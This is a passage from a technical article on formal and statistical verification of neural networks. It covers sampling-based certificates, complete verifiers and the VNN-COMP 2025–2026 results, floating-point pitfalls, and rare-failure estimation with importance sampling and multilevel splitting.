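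The certificate means that g + λ is negative everywhere in the region and that, with 99.9% confidence, d exceeds g + λ for at most 1% of inputs, so the failure rate is at most 1%. Running 688 random tests with no failures would certify the same bound. DeepPAC's extra condition rejects some networks that pass every random test but whose scores slope towards a wrong answer in one corner of the region. Violating inputs may still exist among the 1% where g + λ is too low.

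Unlike plain counting, the method also depends on the dimension of the input. MNIST images have 784 pixels and ten possible answers, which gives about 7,000 quantities to adjust, and the calculation ran out of memory even with θ at 0.4. DeepPAC therefore fits each wrong answer separately and refines only the largest coefficients. It then measures λ again on new samples. Because only λ can vary in this step, 1,582 samples are enough for θ = 0.01 at 99.9% confidence.

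Li, Yang and colleagues compared the tools on 12 digit-recognition networks by looking for the largest change per pixel, on a scale of 255, that each tool would accept. ERAN supplied a proven lower limit for the true value, and PGD, a standard attack, supplied an upper limit by finding misclassified images. PROVERO mostly accepted changes of more than 100, above the attack's upper limit. DeepPAC's values mostly fell between the two limits.

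PROVERO's certificates were true. When hundreds of pixels change at random, the effects largely cancel out, so fewer than 1% of the changed images may fool the network even where an attack easily finds one that does. DeepPAC's values are more useful to someone worried about attacks. In experiments they were close to the true limit, but DeepPAC's theorem does not guarantee this.

On ImageNet, DeepPAC tested two networks trained to resist attacks, with changes of up to 4 per pixel. With ten classes, it certified 30 and 29 of 50 images, in under 30 minutes each. With all 1,000 classes, it certified 10 and 6 of 50. Li, Yang and colleagues also tried it on a commercial image-recognition service whose internals they could not access. DeepPAC could not certify a picture of a dandelion, but its fitted function led to a changed version that the service labelled "sky".

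### SAVER and unbounded inputs

Verifiers usually assume that inputs are bounded, but sensor noise often follows an unbounded distribution. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by sampling. The user supplies an input distribution, a set in which the output should stay, and the required probability. For each sampled input, SAVER computes the distance from the output to the edge of the set, counting it as negative if the output is inside. The largest distance in the sample shows how far the set must grow to contain the output with the required probability, or how far it can shrink and still do so.

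In one example, the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. The output should stay within 20,000 of the origin with probability 99.9%. SAVER offers two ways to choose the number of samples. At 99.9% confidence, scenario optimisation requires 12,510, while the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the error of the whole distribution curve, requires 3,800,452. Both methods confirmed the requirement. Even the smaller number is nearly twice the 6,905 samples needed. With a single distance to adjust, the chance that n samples lead to too small a set is 0.999ⁿ, as in a clean run.

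SAVER then shrank the set to a radius of about 16,200 using scenario optimisation and about 770 using DKW. The smaller set has a weaker guarantee. It contains 99.9% of the sampled outputs, but the DKW calculation allows an error of 0.1 percentage points, so SAVER certifies only 99.8%.

The difference is larger in a simulation where a network steers a taxiing Cessna using noisy camera images. The aircraft had to be within one metre of the centre line after 100 metres, with 90% probability, and the tests did not confirm this. Scenario optimisation widened the limit to 2.25 metres and certified 90%. DKW widened it to only 1.9 metres, but with an allowed error of ten percentage points, so it certified 80%.

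Some newer tools put proven limits on such probabilities. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability and use samples only to guide the search. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a tool that splits the problem as a verifier does but estimates the final probabilities by sampling, so its verdict holds with a statistical confidence level.

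### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each. Drawing a set of weights from that distribution produces an ordinary network. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) draw many such networks and run a verifier on each to check whether any input in a given region changes the prediction. The share of networks with such an input estimates the probability that a randomly drawn network has one.

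Here the verifier covers the inputs exhaustively and the sampling covers the weights, which reverses the usual roles. The method certifies with 92.5% confidence that the estimate is within 0.075 of the true probability. This takes at most 292 networks, and fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The sample has to be small because each test is a verification problem. An image took about two minutes on average.

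The verifier limited the experiments to a small network that distinguishes ones from sevens, and to changes in a small part of each image. For larger networks, including one for traffic signs with over four million weights, Cardelli and colleagues replaced the verifier with an attack. A failed attack does not show that no violating input exists, so the result covers only the share of networks that this attack can fool. In both cases the weights come from an approximation to the intended distribution, and the guarantee applies to the approximation. In the experiments, three common approximations gave networks of similar accuracy but considerably different estimated robustness.

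### Estimates that rely on an assumed shape

Some tools use random or evenly spread tests but lack the guarantee that a plain count gives. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes one entrant, SobolBox, which spreads test points evenly over the input region and starts its search for extreme outputs from those points. Its "safe" verdicts carry the label "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they can be wrong. The clean-run formula doesn't apply to them because evenly spread points are not independent random draws.

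RoMA changes an input at random, often thousands of times, and records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer each time. It assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a transformation, and fits a curve to them. The estimated failure rate is the area under the curve above a threshold. RoMA can therefore estimate a rate even if no test failed, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits the scores.

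In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, which computes the failure rate exactly by dividing up the input region. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small networks.

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for Exact Count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
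| 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |

Where an exact rate is available, every RoMA estimate is within one percentage point of it. No exact rate is available for the five ACAS Xu networks in the comparison, because Exact Count timed out on them, while RoMA finished in under 16 minutes. Simply counting failures in a random sample would also give an estimate within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, with at most 9,701 tests and no assumption about the scores. RoMA would be more useful for failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the comparison includes no such case.

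### A proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators use RoMA to certify AI systems. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to control risk but provide neither a numerical limit nor a method for checking one. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer would then sample correctly classified inputs, run RoMA around each one and average the results. Hoeffding's inequality turns the average into an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

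The certificate would therefore be a claim that random disturbances of the specified kind rarely change a correct answer. It would not cover inputs that the system gets wrong without a disturbance.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, as in aviation, and divide it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. The example is a proof of concept and contains no measured failure rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would need at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. The limit is also per hour, but RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image, and a camera may take 100,000 images an hour.

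The evidence for RoMA's accuracy is its comparison with Exact Count, which does not show that RoMA can check a limit of 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl regard the comparison as confirming that statistical methods are accurate enough for mission-critical uses, but the lowest exact rate in it was 10.6%, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times the limit. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while only about one in 1,000 samples lies beyond three. A few thousand scores can fit the curve well near the mean and still provide almost no evidence about the distribution's shape that far out.

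Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the scores are not normally distributed, that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system, and that Hoeffding's inequality may reject systems that are safe enough. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range. Text is particularly difficult. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz added typing errors to sentences, the scores of two language models failed a normality test, although the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive count.

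If the scores fail that test, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they pass and declaring the rest uncertified, so the certificate would cover less than the authority had asked for. A public body could still set the limit and require the developer to meet it, as they propose, without using RoMA. For a tolerance of one in a million, it could ask for 4.6 million independent tests without a failure, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

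## What does an exhaustive proof cost?

The number of random tests needed for a certificate can be calculated from the tolerance and the confidence alone. No such formula exists for the time a proof takes, which depends on the network, the property and the set of inputs. One property of a network may take seconds to prove, and another property of the same network may take days.

### Linear pieces

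A ReLU network does two things to its inputs: it forms weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, and it replaces negative results with zero. Fix the sign of every ReLU's input, and only weighted sums remain, so the whole network becomes one linear formula. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first ReLU switches on or off where x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the second where x₁ = x₂. These two lines are the diagonals of the square of possible inputs. They cut it into four triangles, each with its own formula.

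| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Output y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 2x₁ | 2 |
| + | − | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| − | + | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| − | − | 0 | 0 |

Four short calculations therefore prove that the output y is at most 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs. Each is easy because a linear formula on a region with straight edges takes its largest value at a corner, and linear programming finds that corner quickly even with thousands of variables.

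The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But no input can produce most of these patterns. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 ReLUs, and 50 flat cuts can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so at most that many of the layer's roughly 10¹⁵ sign patterns can occur. Many ReLUs are also stable, meaning that their input is always positive or always negative within the set X that the property covers. A verifier can treat stable ReLUs as linear, so it may need to split only the unstable ones.

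### Bound, split, bound again

A complete verifier tries to avoid listing the cases by first computing an upper bound on the output for all of X at once. In the example, interval arithmetic puts each sum between −2 and 2 and each ReLU's output between 0 and 2, so y ≤ 4. This bound is too weak because the two ReLUs reach 2 at different corners of the square.

A sloping line gives a better bound. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above z/2 + 1, the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

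y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels, but interval arithmetic cannot use the cancellation because it bounds each sum separately. The bound is still above 2, so the verifier splits the first ReLU into its two cases.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The line for the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this case is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂. The bound becomes 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3, so the verifier splits the second ReLU as well. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

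The proof took three cases instead of four because the first case was settled without splitting the second ReLU. A proof for a larger network can avoid far more splits. In a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, a case settled after ten splits covers 2²⁹⁰ sign patterns.

The amount of work also depends on the margin by which the property holds or fails. The weaker property y ≤ 3 needs no split. The property y ≤ 1.9 is false, and the input (1, 0) refutes it immediately. Proofs usually take longest when a property is only just true, because the bounds then have to be almost exact.

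The way a network is written also affects how much computation a proof takes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same function. One way to do this is to replace a number z with c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z), which equals z for every c. If c lies within the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. Random tests give the same results on both networks, but a proof about the rewritten one may need many more splits.

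### Three ways to organise the search

Albarghouthi distinguishes two kinds of verification method. Constraint-based methods, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) and mixed-integer programming, turn the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Abstraction-based methods pass whole sets of inputs through the network. The branch-and-bound tools that now lead the field compute bounds by abstraction and split the problem into smaller cases.

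An SMT solver treats the sign of each ReLU's input as a true-or-false variable and looks for a violation of the property. One component chooses signs, and another checks whether any input fits both the signs and the violation. If none does, the solver records which signs caused the conflict and never tries that combination again. In the example, it would look for an input with y > 2, find this impossible while the first ReLU is off, and then consider only cases where it is on. NeuralSAT, fourth in the 2026 competition, works this way. Reluplex, also an SMT solver, first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs the links that turn out wrong, and splits a ReLU only if repairs keep failing.

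Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 2 and output r, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 2a, r ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. A general-purpose optimiser then looks for the largest possible y. It first allows fractional values of a, which in the example gives the same bound of 3 as the sloping lines, and then branches on a = 0 and a = 1.

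Specialised branch-and-bound tools follow the same pattern but compute quick bounds for each case, like the sloping lines above, instead of solving it exactly. They do this for many cases at once on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, also adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds, and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. For networks with few inputs, tools often split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

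### What NP-completeness implies

In the paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others, such as those that describe a violation. A "yes" is easy to check because, given the right pattern of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, one linear program finds such an input.

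The other half of the result is that the question is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The competition has a benchmark that encodes such problems as networks with one hidden layer. The network for a problem with v variables and c clauses has v inputs, each between 0 and 1, and c + 2v ReLUs.

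The following construction has the same numbers. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The ReLU

ReLU(r − p − q)

then outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Values between 0 and 1 could cheat, so each variable gets two more ReLUs, which compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1). This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these terms up, and the property to refute is that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Whoever decides that property has solved the logic problem. Random tests would be useless here, because the only violating inputs are corners of the input cube, which have no volume.

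No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks, and faster computers will raise the limit on what can be verified but not remove it.

The theorem concerns the worst cases in an unlimited family of networks, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. A trained network has a fixed size and was not built to encode a logic puzzle. Even the puzzles are manageable at moderate size. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each, although PyRAT solved only 59. Usually, the only way to find out how long a proof takes is to run the verifier.

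A single violating input disproves a property, but nobody knows whether every true property has a short proof. A verifier's proof may consist of millions of cases.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and now

Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks takes much less time than it once did. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The standard benchmark checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

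*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of the latest annual contest between verifiers, held in July 2026. Each tool had 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the new tool Vibecheck each decided all 186 problems, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The problems include the four networks on which Reluplex had timed out trying to prove the 1,500-point limit.

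Better hardware explains only part of this. In 2025 a tool called nnenum also decided all 186 problems using ordinary processors, without a graphics card. It proved the first problem on the list in 1.4 seconds, most of which was startup time.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit that averaged 141 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

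Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Writing a competitive verifier therefore takes much less work than it used to, regardless of how much computation a proof needs.

The overall share of problems solved is a poor guide to performance on large networks, because the problems differ so much. Almost a third of them come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. If α,β-CROWN solved all of those again, as it did in 2025, it solved 91% of the rest. The following table gives the best result on several benchmarks.

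| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around each sentence's numerical code | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 (2025) |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories | 116 s | 186 of 186 (2026) |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Stable, monotonic and plausible predictions | about 350 s | 62 of 62 (2026) |
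| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 100 s | 125 of 200 (2025) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 s | 160 of 200 (2026) |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 100 s | 175 of 200 (2025) |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | Local robustness, from one pixel to all 150,528 | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 (2025) |

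A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN decided every VGG16 problem but fewer than two thirds of the transformer ones. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so their behaviour is not piecewise linear.

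The transformer benchmark excludes images for which a simple method could prove the network robust or an attack could fool it, so the remaining images are harder than average. The networks also had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Verifiers are still improving quickly on medium-sized image networks. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026, with the same time limit.

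SuperSimple, a 2026 competition entrant, runs a standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting any ReLUs. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544). Most false properties therefore take little computing time to refute, while most of the true ones in the competition need tighter bounds or splits. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because several benchmarks exclude problems that a method like SuperSimple's can prove.

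Most of the properties concern small changes to one input, or limits on the output of a small controller. Some are very narrow. In one benchmark, the property is that an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Others are closer to what an engineer would want to know, such as whether a database component gives a larger estimate for a larger request, or whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable.

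*Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on the meaning of an input, since no formula picks out, say, all pictures of a car 20 metres ahead. Three benchmarks address this by adding a second network that generates images. In one, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly from the picture. This reduces the problem to five inputs, and the best tools decided 20 of 21 cases in 2026. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and real cameras may produce others.

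### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can reduce the computation a proof needs by training the network to be easier to verify. The basic method uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs over a small box of inputs around each training image. Training then reduces the worst error those bounds allow, instead of only the error on the image itself. Over many steps, the intervals become narrower and more ReLUs become stable, so the verifier has fewer to split into cases.

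Ladner and colleagues describe six image networks trained by a variant of this method. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed them as a benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved local robustness. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 255.

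| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

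Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained for a radius of 2 and about 57% for those trained for a radius of 8. Fewer proofs timed out at radius 8 than at radius 2, because the training had pushed the network further towards behaviour that is easy to bound. A larger radius normally makes proofs harder, since it covers many more inputs. For a vehicle that has to recognise pedestrians, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 57% would be far more dangerous than the errors from small disturbances that the proof rules out.

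The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At a radius of 2, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if the property held in every run that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard one. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of training. The competition used 60 of these problems, 36 of which had taken at least 100 seconds or had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

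### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds 1 last, the result is 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds thousands of terms.

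Rounding can make a proved property false for the running program. In the two-ReLU network, y is below 2 for all real inputs in the square with x₁ below 1. If x₂ = 1 and x₁ is the largest 32-bit number below 1, which is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the exact sum is 2 − 2⁻²⁴. That sum needs 25 binary digits, and the computer rounds it to 2. The second ReLU outputs 0, so the program returns 2 and violates the property.

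Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that an attacker can search for such cases systematically. They found images that neural networks misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified the networks as robust on those images. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

The same problem arose in the competition itself in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Allowing a small tolerance did not solve it. If the tolerance enlarges the set of permitted inputs, one tool can correctly prove the property for the original set while another finds a valid counterexample in the enlarged set.

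For 2026 the organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and required counterexamples to obey the input limits exactly. If a counterexample's output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, it earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the verdicts reproducible but do not make them valid for other implementations. The deployed program may well be another implementation, such as the compiled digit network described earlier, which changed a few answers when it processed images in batches of a different size.

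A proof about exact arithmetic can also cover the running program if it leaves a margin for rounding. If an engineer can show that rounding changes the output by at most e, it is enough to prove that the exact output stays below the limit by more than e. The engineer has to establish e for the hardware and software in use, and the method doesn't work for properties that hold by a margin of e or less. The verifier must also allow for rounding in its own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that it does so on ordinary processors, but they make no such claim for graphics processors, which the fastest tools use.

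Ordinary programming errors in the verifier are a further risk. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported that it had proved 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, 18. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. They hope eventually to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Such a check would catch a faulty verifier, but it would cover rounding in the deployed network only if the proof accounted for it.

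## Can failures too rare for plain sampling still be estimated?

A good network may fail so rarely that ordinary random tests never hit a failure. A clean run of 3/θ tests can still bound the failure rate, but measuring it takes many more, because the accuracy depends on how many failures the tester sees. For small p, the typical error of the estimate p̂ is about √(p/n), so the relative error is

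√(p/n) / p = 1/√(np),

where np is the expected number of failures. With n = 1/p tests, the tester expects one failure, and the typical error is as large as the failure rate itself. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p tests. For p = 10⁻⁹ that is 10¹¹ tests, the figure given in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022). An error of 1% takes 10,000/p tests, which comes to 10¹⁰ simulations for p = 10⁻⁶, as *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out.

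Two techniques, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, reduce these numbers by steering the tests towards failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the tests from a different distribution Q, under which failures are commoner, and corrects for the change afterwards. Let D(x) and Q(x) be the probability densities of an input x under the two distributions. A failure at x then counts with the weight w(x) = D(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is

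p̂ = (1/n) · (sum of w(xᵢ) over the tests xᵢ that fail).

If an input is 1,000 times more common under Q than under D, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate, as long as Q can produce every failing input that D can. The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as D, but a tester who knew that distribution would already know the failure rate.

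Suppose a single number x describes the crosswind in a simulated landing and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The aircraft leaves the runway if x is 4 or more, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would need about 3.2 million landings for a relative error of 10%. The tester instead draws x from Q, a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half of the landings fail. The weight is w(x) = e⁸⁻⁴ˣ, so a failure at x = 4 counts as 1/2,981 of a failure, and one in a stronger wind counts as less. About 450 landings then give the same 10% error.

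Now suppose that the aircraft also leaves the runway when x is −3 or less, in a strong wind from the other side. This has a probability of 0.00135, which makes the true failure rate about 44 times what it was before. A draw from the distribution centred on 4 falls below −3 about once in a trillion times, so the 450 landings will almost certainly include no such case, and the tester will again report 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of 10%. The estimate is still unbiased, because a failure at x = −3 would have a weight of about 485 million, but the average would take trillions of landings to approach the true rate. In 3,000 landings drawn by plain sampling, the tester would see about four of these failures.

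*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this example. If Q covers only one of two failure regions, the estimate settles close to the probability of that region alone, and the spread of the results does not reveal the error.

### Learning where the failures are

Real inputs have many components and nobody knows in advance which inputs cause failures, so programs have to learn the sampling distribution Q. The cross-entropy method starts with a looser definition of failure, such as a landing that drifts halfway to the runway's edge. It fits a distribution to the tests that fail by this definition, draws new tests from that distribution, and repeats with stricter definitions until it reaches the real one.

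A program that learns in this way can miss a failure region early on. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions, where adaptive methods easily miss the third. The paper proposes using distributions with heavier tails, which produce extreme inputs more often, and automatically choosing how many components to fit. This gave much better estimates in the example, but it can't guarantee that the program has found every region.

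A common safeguard is to draw some of the tests from D itself. If a share α comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from D, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In the landing example with α = 0.5, 3,000 of 6,000 landings would be drawn from D, and they would probably reveal the failures on the other side. The safeguard works only for overlooked regions common enough to show up in that many plain tests.

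This limits what anyone can guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound for importance sampling that holds for any finite number of tests. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the observed variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. A good choice of Q reduces V, but the last term stays. With α = 0.5 and 99% confidence it is about 25/n, while a clean run of plain tests certifies 4.6/n. For a tolerance of one in a million, the bound therefore takes more tests than plain sampling, even if the targeted tests find nothing.

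A better formula could shrink the last term but not remove it. If the targeted distribution leaves out a failure region, only the tests drawn from D can reveal it, so only those tests can help rule it out. To do better, the tester must assume something about where failures can lie. Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound by assuming, roughly, that increasing any component of the input never turns a failure into a success. This assumption does not hold in the landing example, where the aircraft fails at both ends of the scale.

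Importance sampling can still give a tighter bound when failures are fairly common. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights, with a failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million tests, their method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. In their other example, a car that brakes behind another, the failure rate was 0.845%. Neither failure rate is too low for plain sampling to estimate. DNV, the assurance company that took part in the work, adds in its plain account, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, that any such bound also depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions being realistic.

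*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the variance of an importance sampling estimate increases roughly exponentially with the number of input dimensions, although a well-designed Q can reduce it. In a simulation with many steps, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Even if each step has a weight of at most 2, a run of 100 steps can have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so a few runs may determine the whole estimate.

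### Multilevel splitting

Because of this problem, Webb and colleagues chose multilevel splitting, which needs no weights. Kahn and Harris had described the method in 1951 for particles passing through matter. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version, in which the program chooses the intermediate events as it runs.

1. The tester defines a score s(x) that is negative when the network satisfies the property and zero or more when it violates it. For a classifier, the score is the network's highest output for a wrong answer minus its output for the right one.
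2. The program draws 10,000 inputs from D and computes their scores. It sets the first level, L₁, so that a tenth of the inputs reach it.
3. It discards the other nine tenths and copies the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Each copy takes a random walk of 1,000 small steps. If a step would lead to a score below L₁ or out of the permitted region, the copy stays where it is. For a non-uniform D, the program also refuses some steps towards less probable inputs. At the end, the copies should be spread over all inputs that score at least L₁, in the proportions that D gives them.
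5. The program sets the next level from the new scores and repeats the selection, copying and walking until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine factors of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate. If the random walks produced independent inputs, each factor would have a relative error of 3%, and their product about 9%. The eight rounds of walks take 80 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would need about 120 billion for the same accuracy.

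If the network never violates the property, the level never reaches zero and the program would run for ever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a threshold, and report a failure rate of zero. The threshold can be extremely low, such as the e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹) used in one experiment. A reported zero means the estimate would have been below the threshold, but the true rate may be above it if the walks missed some failures.

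### The CollisionDetection experiment

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on the 500 car-collision properties mentioned earlier, which come from the CollisionDetection benchmark. The network has only six inputs, so complete verifiers had already established which properties can fail, and the researchers could check splitting's answers against those results.

Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that can fail, including the eight that plain sampling had missed, and it reported zero for all 328 that hold. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. When ten billion tests miss a violation, the failure rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so splitting found failures at rates that plain sampling could hardly have detected.

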